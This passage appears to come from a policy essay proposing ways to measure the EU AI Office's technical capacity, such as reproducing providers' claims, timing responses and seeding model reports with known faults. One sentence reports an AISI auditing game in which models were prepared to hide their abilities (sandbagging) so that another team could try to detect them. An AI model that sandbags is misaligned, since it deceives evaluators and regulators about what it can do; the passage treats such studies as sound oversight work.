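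Another measure is how many of a provider's important claims the office has checked itself. Pour Demain and other groups asked EU leaders to build this ability in a November 2026 open letter, which Uuk summarised. The office could list the ten most important claims in each Model Report and record whether its staff had reproduced the result, checked the underlying records, or only read the company's account.

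Speed is also worth measuring, as long as the measurement continues until something changes. The AI Office sent its first formal requests quickly, but an office can send a request without understanding the model, and it would send more if politicians judged it by how many it sent. The time from a credible warning to a completed test, and from the test to a working safeguard, would be harder to manipulate.

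The Commission could also record the changes companies make to their safety practices, such as those it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about, and note which changes resulted from the Office's work. This measure would be imperfect, because companies often have several reasons for a change and a good regulator may deter problems that never appear in any record.

The most direct test of technical capacity would be to give staff members reports with known faults and count how many they find. AISI has run a similar test, an "auditing game" on sandbagging, in which one team prepared models that hid their abilities and another tried to identify them. For the AI Office, outside experts could plant 20 faults in realistic Model Reports, such as a test with too few attempts or a score from the wrong version of the model. They would also include sound reports, because otherwise a reviewer who objected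 to everything would get a perfect score.

If staff found 14 of the 20 faults, their detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. Detecting a modest improvement would require a larger exercise or several runs. But the Office could run the exercise before the 2027 recruits arrive and again a year later, with new faults of similar difficulty. It would then have some evidence of whether 40 more people had made it better at judging a model, and the faults that staff still missed could help it decide whom to hire next.
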